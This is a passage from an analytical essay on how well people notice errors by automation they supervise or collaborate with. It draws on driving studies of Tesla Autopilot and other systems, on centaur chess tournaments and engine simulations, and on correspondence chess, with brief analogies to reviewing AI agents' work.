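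Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that people constantly predict what they are about to see and act when the prediction fails. A driver who predicts that the car will brake lets an obstacle grow larger in her view before she reacts. They cite a supporting experiment on cruise control. When a car ahead braked, drivers whose adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for other cars.

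Expectation is probably only part of the explanation. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, although they were looking at it by the end. Among the trusting drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't crash, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have used trust to explain why they had done nothing.

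The setting may have encouraged the drivers to wait. There was no other traffic, the obstacles were harmless, and the researchers sat in the back seat. All the participants worked for Volvo, which made the car. The crash rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road.

An earlier failure did not clearly protect drivers, unlike in Manzey's space capsule experiment. Sixteen of the 76 drivers had seen the car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they reached the garbage bag, and 5 of them still hit it. But the car eventually steered back on its own if the driver did nothing, so some of them may have learned from the drift that waiting works.

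The study by Pipkorn and colleagues uses the same drivers, so it is not an independent replication. A more recent simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. When drivers supervised hands-off automation, they made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than when they drove by hand, but there was no consistent difference in when they first looked at the hazard.

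Victor and colleagues conclude that a car that relies on its driver should require the driver to share control at all times. Their results show why supervision can fail, but they did not test this recommendation, because none of their drivers used shared steering.

### Wrong actions and missing actions

Touching the wheel seems to help in some experiments and not in others, perhaps because the automation failed in different ways. In the experiment by George and colleagues, the automation wrongly turned the wheel towards the motorcyclist, and a driver holding the wheel could feel it turn. On the Swedish test track, the automation failed to act and drove straight on as it had for half an hour, and the wheel gave the driver no sign that anything had changed.

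Other results fit this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which a car silently drifted out of its lane, and inattentive drivers intervened successfully more often when they were required to keep their hands on the wheel. Vreuls's pilots also missed far more failures when the autopilot stopped responding than when it moved the controls wrongly. When Bhardwaj's automation missed an obstacle, it too failed by not acting, and shared steering did not reduce collisions with those obstacles, though so few drivers crashed that this is weak support.

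If the explanation is right, shared control helps a person detect a missing action only when her own part of the work would make her look for it. A driver steering through a curve needs to know where the road goes, whatever the automation does, but she doesn't need to know this if she is only resting her hands on a wheel that turns itself.

These experiments provide much less evidence about long-term use of shared control. Abbink expects drivers who share control to keep their skills because they never stop steering. De Winter replies that, according to research on motor learning, physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn and may hinder them. Neither has evidence from drivers who used shared control for months.

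However, steering may not be the skill most at risk. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people who returned to a tracking task after one to two years did worse in the first 15 minutes than at the end of their original practice. But they also cite research suggesting that people generally retain tracking skills well and forget step-by-step procedures more easily. The drivers who hit the garbage bag still knew how to steer round it, but after half an hour in which the car made no mistakes, or only one that it corrected itself, they expected it to do the steering.

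## What records of Tesla drivers show

In simulator and test-track experiments, drivers face failures that researchers have arranged, usually within the first hour. Tesla owners have supervised their cars on public roads for years, and researchers have recorded some of them with cameras installed in the cars. These recordings cover far more driving than any experiment, but the failures were not planned, so nobody knows how many there were for drivers to catch.

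### The driver's job and the record of it

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane, holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), first released as FSD Beta, also drives on ordinary streets with junctions and traffic lights. Both systems put the driver in a supervisory role, because the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the car does something wrong, even if it gives no warning.

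*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) gives an example of what researchers can record around a disengagement, when the driver or the system switches the automation off. It combined signals from the car's internal network with GPS positions and video for two drivers, who made 98 trips (about 97 hours) over three years. The signals show when Autopilot was on and how the car was moving, but someone has to watch the video to judge why it went off. The study also found that even small turns of the steering wheel or small changes of speed could switch Autopilot off, so some disengagements may be accidental.

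### Nearly nineteen thousand disengagements

The largest of these studies, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, examined 18,928 disengagements and marked those that involved a "tricky situation", meaning one that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people judged each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They found no case in which the driver had failed to.

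The abstract lists 8,729 tricky situations, while *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, lists 8,682. Only the summary breaks down the responses, so the numbers of cases below are calculated from its percentages.

| Driver's response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in anticipation, before the situation developed | 90.6% | 7,866 |
| Responded promptly | 4.5% | 391 |
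| Responded late or missed it | 0% | 0 |
| Other | 4.9% | 425 |

The first row is the most impressive, but it involves little error detection. A driver who took part in the study wrote under Rei's summary that Autopilot handled the crest of a hill badly, which accounted for many of his disengagements. If he takes over before the crest, he is predicting an error rather than noticing one. This is good for safety and requires an accurate idea of what the car can't do, but it is a different ability from noticing an error where he expected the car to cope.

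Fridman and colleagues deliberately combined the two abilities. Their term "functional vigilance" covers both detecting critical signals and knowing when to drive by hand, according to The Drive's critical 2019 article *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. That is a reasonable measure of how safely people use Autopilot, but for error detection the relevant number is closer to 391 than to 8,682.

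Fridman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the good result. Drivers learned the system's limits by using it, and tricky situations were common enough to stop them trusting it too much. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, and met an average of one tricky situation every 13 Autopilot miles, or about every 12 minutes at motorway speed. They were therefore much more like participants in short experiments with frequent failures than like someone supervising a machine that almost never fails. As Rei points out, the explanation implies that drivers may get worse as the system gets better, which was also Bainbridge's worry about automated plants. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had even the second generation of Tesla's hardware, so the study can't show whether drivers got worse as the system improved.

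The drivers were also unusual. The Drive notes that the owners in MIT's wider study volunteered through flyers, social networks and Tesla forums, and might have driven carefully to make the system look good. The article's writer acknowledges that he is not neutral about Fridman. The driver who commented on Slashdot said he remembered the cameras and paid extra attention only about 1% of the time. This is one driver's estimate, but it suggests that being filmed matters less than who volunteers.

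### Hazards that leave no record

A more serious weakness is that the researchers identified tricky situations from disengagements, so they may have missed cases in which a driver never noticed a hazard and never took over.

Suppose Carla and David each drive a car whose Autopilot makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a year, such as failing to slow down for a vehicle merging from the right. Carla notices 95 and takes over in time. David notices 60. Whenever they miss one, another driver makes room and Autopilot stays on.

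| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the car | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed, with a timely takeover | 95 | 60 |
| Missed, with no disengagement | 5 | 40 |
| True hit rate | 95% | 60% |
| Timely responses among recorded disengagements | 95 of 95 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

Both drivers score perfectly when judged by their disengagements. David's smaller number of takeovers doesn't show that he missed errors either, because he could equally have driven on easier roads.

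Some missed hazards would end in a late, violent takeover, which would leave a record. The absence of late responses in the MIT study is therefore some evidence against frequent misses, but its strength depends on the proportion of misses that end that way, which is unknown. If one in 20 did, more than about 60 misses would probably have produced at least one late takeover. With 391 prompt responses and at most 60 misses, the hit rate would be at least 87%. If only one in 100 did, there could have been 300 misses, and the hit rate could be as low as 57%. Both estimates use the usual 5% threshold and treat the events as independent.

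Disengagements don't provide a false alarm rate either. More than 10,000 of those in the MIT study involved no tricky situation, but they can't all be counted as false alarms, because a driver may switch Autopilot off just to leave the motorway. A disengagement in a tricky situation may also have been a false alarm, since the car might have handled the situation if the driver had waited.

A log of every time a programmer interrupted an AI agent would have the same problem. It would include the mistakes she stopped but not the ones she missed, such as a wrong price. To find the missed mistakes, someone would have to check a random sample of the agent's work, including the parts she left alone.

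### Where drivers look

Researchers can record where a driver looks whether or not she notices a hazard. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 290 non-critical disengagements that drivers initiated on highways. Before the disengagement, with Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less and glanced away for longer than they did afterwards, when they were driving by hand. Their most frequent glances away from the road were downwards or to the central display for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers didn't make up for them by looking at the road for longer in between.

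The change seems to come from the role itself and not from tiring of it. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper from the same year, examined whether the attention of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic fell as Autopilot stayed on for longer. Their attention fell as soon as they switched Autopilot on, when the share of glances downwards and to the central display rose above 18% and hands-free driving increased by 32%. Observers in Mackworth's clock test got worse over the first half hour, but these drivers appear to have decided at once that the car needed less of their attention.

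That doesn't necessarily contradict Fridman's result, because looking away and missing a hazard are different measures. Suppose a driver looks away for two seconds in every ten. She will have time to see every hazard that stays visible for five seconds, but about 10% of those visible for only one second will appear and disappear while she is looking away. How much looking away matters depends on how quickly hazards develop and on whether she chooses safe moments to do it. Morando and colleagues similarly say, in a passage that CleanTechnica quotes, that nobody knows how much attention is enough with automation on, and that looking away doesn't by itself imply inattention.

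Looking doesn't guarantee that a driver will notice a problem. On the Swedish test track, 21 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Glance data can therefore show that supervisors take more chances, but not how many errors they miss.

### Fourteen new users and their reminders

Most of the drivers discussed above were already used to Autopilot. But in *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation before, following them through their first month with a Tesla Model 3. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

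The car monitored the driver's attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it began a series of *attention reminders*. The display first showed a grey icon of two hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone, then two tones. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

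Mueller and colleagues recorded 3,858 reminders in 12,161 Autopilot miles, or about one every three miles. The table below shows how the drivers' behaviour changed over the month. Its last three rows cover only the seconds around the mildest reminders.

| | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
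| Time with no hands on the wheel | | 33 percentage points more |
| Time looking away from both road and display | | 9 percentage points more |
| Time on activities unrelated to driving | | 9 percentage points more |

Drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car gave a strong warning. They ignored reminders less often but triggered more of them, and by the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. The car slowed down and locked a driver out 16 times. Twelve of these lockouts involved the same driver, and only one of the 16 happened in the last week.

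A driver can become very good at answering reminders without getting any better at detecting errors. Answering a reminder takes only a nudge of the wheel, but drivers have to notice a silent failure without an alert and do more than nudge the wheel to correct it. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes off the road, because the message appeared on the central display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before the mildest reminders and 56% of the time during them. In about half of these cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the car to detect.

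The study doesn't show whether the drivers missed more hazards in the fourth week. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips, and the participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Fourteen people, twelve of them men, are also a small group. But the direction of the change is not peculiar to Tesla. In an earlier study of a Volvo system, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month as at the beginning. (IIHS is an American road safety institute funded by insurers.)

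### Why drivers take over

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* Many of the reasons drivers gave for taking over had nothing to do with an error. They were in a hurry, enjoyed driving or felt embarrassed about how the car looked to others. Some took over because they expected the automation to fail or it had begun to steer towards another vehicle.

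Several drivers compared the car with an internal model of their own driving rather than of the car's normal behaviour. One took over when it did something that "as a human, I would not do", and another when it acted later than he would have. This comparison helps drivers notice a late brake or an odd turn, but it also leads to takeovers that may be unnecessary. One driver intervened before a bend, but his passenger thought the car would have made the turn. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that nobody can tell in such cases whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

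All these drivers had learned to drive by hand. Someone who had only ever supervised would have no driving of her own to compare with the car's, the difficulty Bainbridge reported for the successors of manual plant operators. Interviews with experienced drivers can't show how well such a person would supervise.

Some drivers said they switched FSD Beta off when they were tired, because supervising it took more attention than driving. This sensible choice makes records of supervision look better than they would if those drivers had to supervise at all times. An employee who reviews an AI agent's work at the end of a long day may not have the option of doing the job herself.

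A later study suggests that long use makes supervision easier in some ways but worse in others. Between March and July 2024, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people who had used Full Self-Driving for at least six months, 15 of whom reported using it at least 90% of the time. Many found driving less tiring, and some thought the car saw hazards before they did. One participant said that drivers could "zone out" on long drives and not remember that they were driving. Another had briefly fallen asleep on a highway. A record of disengagements would not show this if the car stayed in its lane while he slept.

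Unexpected behaviour made some of these drivers more alert again. One had never fully trusted the car since it behaved unpredictably at familiar junctions, and stayed ready to take over. Another said he had to rebuild his trust after every software update because he no longer knew what the car would do. Manzey's students likewise kept checking after seeing an early failure. But an update can also replace the failures drivers have learned to expect with new ones, so knowing where the old version failed may mislead them.

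Some participants felt less confident when they went back to driving by hand, and one felt nervous. That could be an early sign of lost skill, or they may have come to prefer the car's driving. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test skill or error detection, and they recruited participants largely through social media and personal contacts.

### Takeovers in other cars

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models from 23 makes, including four Tesla models. The makers' own systems were driving in about two-thirds of the recordings, and openpilot, open-source driving software that owners install themselves, was driving in the rest.

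Drivers often switch automation off to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. Earlier studies, such as *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), also considered this. Wang and Zhou reviewed the videos and excluded these planned takeovers, which left 6,206.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the automation went off. This does not show that drivers were vigilant, because the median gap was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is often what switches the automation off. The time of a disengagement is therefore slightly different from the time the driver reacted, and neither is the time the driver noticed the problem.

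Taking over didn't immediately make the situation safer. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

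This doesn't necessarily mean that they noticed the problem late. A car that is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 8 seconds. If neither changes speed, the figure is 7 seconds one second later. For it to rise, the driver has to brake hard enough to satisfy

relative deceleration > (closing speed)² ÷ gap

which in this example is about 0.6 m/s², or gentle braking. Until her braking reaches that level, the margin goes on shrinking even if she reacted at once. The result is therefore mainly a warning about correction. A supervisor needs to notice an error early enough to leave time for her own response to take effect.

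Wang and Zhou could measure the time to collision after 3,662 takeovers, and it fell below two seconds in 142 of them. They also reviewed 323 events in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded data, or appeared there late or in the wrong place. The cause is unclear because the recording equipment may have lost track of a vehicle that the car's own system detected.

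The part of the study most useful for understanding error detection also includes times when drivers did not take over. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake by hand and used it to predict how quickly each car should have been closing on the vehicle ahead. They then compared 1,887 episodes in which a car was catching up to the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds.

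Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than the model predicted. *Looming* is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. For every 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the prediction, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. A difference of 0.01 per second is about the same as having 9.1 seconds to a collision instead of 10.

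This fits what Tesla users said about comparing the car with their own driving, but the evidence is modest. Adding the comparison to a statistical model that already included speed and looming only slightly improved how well it picked out disengagements (from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Wang and Zhou also used different rules to choose the episodes with and without a takeover. They can't work out how often drivers missed a problem, and they say that calculating rates per hour of driving would require continuous recordings.

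### Crashes and the miles behind them

Official investigations start with errors that caused harm. Josh Brown died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry turning across its path. According to The Drive, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and that the car had no adequate way of monitoring its driver. The Drive criticises Fridman and colleagues for treating the freedom to try Autopilot anywhere as a way of learning its limits, when that freedom had contributed to Brown's death.

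In 2018, Walter Huang's Model X drifted into a damaged highway barrier. Mukherjee and colleagues write that investigators attributed the crash to both gaps in the design of the car's driver-assistance system and Huang's excessive reliance on it. They also mention the death of Hans von Ohain, a Tesla employee, in Colorado in 2022.

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed a broader investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after Tesla had issued a recall. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, so closing the first was not a finding that drivers now supervised the system well enough.

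These crashes prove that drivers can miss errors with fatal results, which the MIT data alone might lead a reader to doubt, but they don't show how often this happens. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and he blamed complacency. But if experienced users drive 95% of the miles, they will have 95% of the accidents even if experience makes no difference.

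Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search company iSeeCars that gives Tesla 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles, the highest rate of any make in its data. The rate covers all driving in Teslas from the 2018 to 2022 model years, whether or not the automation was on, so it doesn't isolate the risk of driving while supervising automation. But it does show that the absence of crashes in the MIT study is weak evidence of safety. At that rate, about 0.0006 fatal crashes would be expected in the study's roughly 112,500 Autopilot miles, and even drivers ten times as dangerous would almost certainly have had none.

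By around 2023 or 2024, Tesla owners had driven more than a billion miles with Full Self-Driving, enough to calculate a meaningful fatal crash rate. To compare that rate fairly with the rate for driving by hand, researchers would need the crashes and miles for each mode, on similar roads, in similar weather and with similar drivers. They would also have to decide how to classify crashes just after a takeover, since a driver who switches the automation off a second before impact is technically driving by hand.

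Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the car and its driver together. To find out how well drivers detect errors, researchers would also need to know how many errors the automation made, including the harmless ones. A more reliable system could have fewer crashes per mile even if its drivers missed a larger share of its errors.

### Drivers who steer with the car

People can apparently supervise a machine well when it often fails in places they have learned to recognise and they can switch it off at any time. They also look away more as soon as it takes over, and new users test how much inattention the car allows. The share of unexpected errors they catch is still unknown.

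The Tesla records don't show whether collaborators would catch more errors than supervisors, because they include no collaborative group. Drivers either supervise Autopilot or steer by hand, with no automated steering to check. A driver who tries to help Autopilot steer usually ends up steering alone, since even a small turn of the wheel can switch it off.

Some of the Full Self-Driving users whom Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed came closer to collaborating with the car, pressing the accelerator to influence what it did while it kept steering. Nobody has compared their error detection with that of drivers who only watched. Some carmakers sell systems that stay on when the driver steers. Continuous recordings from those cars could provide the data on collaborating drivers needed for this comparison, if researchers looked for errors in all of the driving and not just around disengagements.

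## What chess played with engines shows

Chess players have collaborated with computers since the 1990s, and the records of their games include every move. A *centaur* is a team of one or more people and one or more chess programs, or *engines*. The person analyses the position with the engines' help and decides each move, so every move is a chance to catch an engine's error. Centaurs also played many games against engines playing on their own, and those games give some idea of what the people added.

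### From advanced chess to freestyle

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, introduced an early form of chess played with engines, which he called advanced chess. From 1998, leading players played each other in León, Spain, and could consult computers during their games. According to *Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008), the rules strictly limited how players could use the computer and allowed no help from other people. Most people assumed that the human would be in charge and use the machine mainly to check for blunders. In that arrangement, the machine catches the person's errors more than the reverse.

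In eight online freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, entrants could use any programs, computers and human helpers they liked. In most of them, each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. Until the seventh tournament, an entrant could also let an engine play on its own.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament under the name ZackS. They were rated 1685 and 1398, while some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score less than 1% of the points. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

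### How the amateurs chose a move

*PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (Stephen and Cramton, 2005) gives the winners' own account of their method. At each move, they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They divided the candidates between them, and each explored some lines of play in depth. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the assessments of two engines, usually Shredder and Fritz.

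They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position. They thought the main weakness of most engines was the *horizon effect*, in which an engine looks a limited number of moves ahead and misses what lies just beyond. A person can reduce this problem by playing a few moves forward and letting the engine analyze from there.

In the decisive game of the final, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move at move 23. The pair moved their queen instead, because they thought this would force their opponent's queen onto a worse square. They won, but the pawn move might have won too, so the result doesn't prove the engines wrong. Researchers can tell from a game record when a centaur overruled an engine only if someone also recorded the engine's advice, and they still need later analysis to establish who was right.

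### Checking Kasparov's claim

In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded from this tournament that a "weak human + machine + better process" could beat a powerful computer playing alone. He found it more striking that the same combination could beat a strong player who used a machine less well. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage.

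The winners were weak at chess but experienced at working with engines. During the tournament, Stephen told ChessBase that he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server (*Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Their "better process" therefore included extensive experience of what engines get wrong.

One tournament is also weak evidence for a general rule. ZackS won the four-game final with one win and three draws. They had won the qualifier and the main tournament by a full point, so luck can't easily explain the whole result. But they missed the final of the next tournament, and by July 2007 they were 33rd on a rating list of 118 freestyle entrants. Strong human players also had mixed results. Six of the last eight teams in 2005 included a titled player, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), but only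 two of about thirty titled players reached the 2006 final.

The comparison with engines playing alone is more relevant to what people added. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) states that centaurs consistently took first place in the freestyle tournaments, but reports from the time show a more mixed record.

| Tournament | How engines playing alone did | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
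| First (2005) | One reached the last eight, then lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer | ZackS, a centaur |
| Second (2006) | One won the main tournament with 7.5 points from 8 games, and four of the eight finalists were engines | Zor_Champ, apparently the engine Hydra |
| Sixth (2007) | One won the main tournament but came sixth of ten in the final | Rajlich, a centaur |

The second tournament is the clearest exception. *Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports 146 entrants. Only 24 of them let an engine play every game unattended, yet engines took half the places in the final. A list of earlier reports in *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* (Nickel, 2006) describes the winning team as "driven by the program Hydra". Nickel's later history says the champion had experience in correspondence chess, so a person may have played some part.

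Games in the second tournament were faster, at 45 minutes for each side plus 5 seconds per move. Nickel suggested that this favoured engines, and the organisers lengthened the games again to give people more time for analysis. Some centaurs, facing up to eight hours of analysis in a day, let the engine play on alone to end the stress, so collaboration did not always keep people involved.

In the sixth final, by contrast, centaurs took the top four places, although the fourth-placed team used a human in only two of its nine games. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how one of these centaurs beat Mission Control, an engine running on 32 processors. The centaur chose an opening line with a fairly new move that took the engine out of its prepared replies. At move 24, the centaur played a move that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control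 did not detect the sacrifice until two or three moves after move 24, and by then its position was lost.

Here the centaur used its own engine to exploit an error by the opponent's engine, in a type of position it had chosen in advance. Nickel reports that centaurs had a clearer advantage in finals, when they knew their opponents beforehand, than in open tournaments, when they learned the pairings at short notice. This suggests that much of what people contributed was preparation, which can win games without anyone noticing an error in their own machine's advice.

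### A win that the engines missed

By 2014, engines were much stronger, but centaurs still seemed to have a small advantage. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a tournament of 30 players after 18 of its 29 rounds. In 96 games against engines playing alone, centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%.

Some of that lead came from playing White more often. Centaurs scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size in 96 games. The two sides also used different computers, engines and opening preparation. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting good openings and almost vanished when they left the opening without an edge.

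One game between two centaurs shows how a person in a collaborative role can miss an engine's error. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had to choose between a rook move that led to a level endgame and a queen check that continued his attack. Several engines rated the moves roughly equal, and he chose the endgame. The check would have won, but only because of a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later. Nickel thought Günes had trusted the engines too much.

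While Günes spent three and a half minutes thinking, his opponent, William Fuller, noticed the winning move. Fuller was watching another engine, Komodo, analyse the check. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to give the check even a slight preference, while Stockfish needed about three minutes. If a person first played the obvious next moves on the board, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

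Günes took part in every decision but still missed the error. He could have caught it by comparing engines and analyzing a promising line further, as ZackS did. A programmer who asks an AI tool whether its price calculation is correct and accepts the answer is in a similar position. She might learn more by entering a product with a discount and a foreign currency and checking the result.

### Agreement with a later engine

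A game's result depends on the opponent as well as the quality of a team's moves, so in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4 (2013), to evaluate 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance was one entrant's games in an event or part of a match, with at least 100 moves to evaluate.

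Regan used two main measures. *Move matching* is the share of a player's moves that were also Stockfish's first choice. *Average error* is how many pawns worse the player's moves were, on average, than Stockfish's first choice, by Stockfish's evaluation. Regan calculated average error both in raw form and scaled to how unbalanced the position was, because players make larger raw errors when one side is already ahead. He left out positions where either side led by more than three pawns.

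Match rate and average error can rank players differently. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on nine moves out of ten, but her other move loses a full pawn, so her average error is 0.1 pawns. Another player matches on only five moves out of ten, but each of his other five loses 0.02 pawns, so his average error is 0.01 pawns.

If centaurs and engines had been equally good, each group would have taken about half of the top places. On move matching, centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both versions of average error, they took slightly fewer than half.

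Average error is the more relevant measure because a person who caught her engine's serious mistakes should have reduced it. Move matching also depends on choices between almost equally good moves, which may reflect taste more than vigilance. A centaur who follows the consensus of several engines might also match a later engine's moves more often than any single engine of her own time does.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the centaurs, because the best results on average error came mostly from a series of engine matches with longer thinking times than the freestyle tournaments allowed. Extra time lets an engine correct some of its own errors, and the centaurs may have matched that improvement by other means. Regan's comparison therefore doesn't rule out that people caught errors, but it shows no clear benefit on average error, where one should appear.

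### Choosing between two advisers

Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to study one part of a centaur player's work, deciding when to trust the machine. Maia, a program trained only on human games that plays like a strong club player, stood in for the human. Its partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. Neither program searched through future moves.

Maia and Leela played as a team against a version of Stockfish. The team played any move both engines recommended, and when their recommendations differed, a "manager" chose between them. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested several managers over 1,000 games each, counting one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

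| Who chose the moves | Points from 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 351.5 |
| Maia alone | 399.5 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 477.5 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 501 |
| Trained manager | 543.5 |
| Oracle | 799 |

Choosing at random gave a result between Maia's and Leela's, so variety alone did not help. The expert manager was a strong version of Stockfish, which evaluated both recommended moves and picked the better one. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 942 points playing the games itself, but as a manager it gained only about 100 points over Maia.

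The reason lies in what the expert evaluated. In position *s*, it chose the move *a* with the highest value of

Q_expert(*s*, *a*)

which is the expected score if the expert itself plays the rest of the game. But the team plays the rest of the game, so a manager should choose by

Q_team(*s*, *a*)

In an invented example, Maia recommends a sharp attack with an expected score of 0.9 for the expert but only 0.4 for the team, because the team will mishandle it. Leela recommends a calmer move with an expected score of 0.8 for the expert and 0.6 for the team. The expert picks the attack, and the team does worse. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the curse of knowledge.

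The trained manager avoided this problem by learning from results which partner tended to do better in each kind of position. It saw only the position, not the recommended moves. Its success fits the amateurs' account in 2005, since they too relied on long experience with particular engines. It also fits an earlier study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found no link between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs.

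However, the trained manager's knowledge was hard to reduce to a rule. In tests from the early 1980s, people were better at judging pawn structures and other long-term features, while machines were better at short-term tactics. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a similar division between Maia and Leela and found no single feature that separated them well. A manager limited to a simple weighted sum of such features always chose the same partner. People may therefore need far more than a short list of weak spots to learn where a modern engine goes wrong.

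The oracle could simulate how both partners and the opponent would play on after each move, which no real player could do without a copy of the opponent. Its score shows how many points good choices could have gained. The trained manager gained roughly a third of those points.

### When the engine is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. Each time, they also strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone still scored about half the points. With the first version, both realistic managers still beat Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the two stronger versions, neither of them beat Leela alone. The oracle still beat it by a considerable margin, even in the most unequal team.

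Some human-like moves were therefore still useful, but the realistic managers could not identify them. The oracle rarely chose Maia's move, which suggests that a few decisions accounted for most of the difference.

This resembles the problem of detecting rare errors. Suppose a manager overrules the engine in 80% of the cases in which its move is worse, but also in 10% of the cases in which its move is better. If the engine's move is worse in 30 of 100 disagreements, the manager corrects 24 errors and spoils 7 good moves. If it is worse in only 5, the manager corrects 4 and spoils 9.5 on average. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, overruling the engine pays only if it is wrong in more than about 11% of disagreements. Below that, a manager with this ability does best by never overruling it, even though it is sometimes wrong. (These numbers are invented to show the effect, which Shoresh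 and Loewenstein did not measure in this form.)

The simulation included no people, and its managers could only choose between two finished recommendations. People who play with engines can ask an engine to look deeper, compare it with another or try a move that neither recommended. These options could make errors easier to detect, so the simulation may underestimate what a skilled person can do. Even so, a person can become unable to improve on the machine while it still makes errors worth correcting.

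### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess gives people much more time to find such errors, because players have days to consider each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who had just won the game's 32nd world championship, describes how it changed.

Edwards describes catching an error by the engines in one of his earlier games. The engines of the time favoured castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the opponent could set up a blockade that made the pawn worthless. Edwards instead made a rook move that no one had tried in that position, and reached an endgame he could win. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart, but he could work out the difference through patient research.

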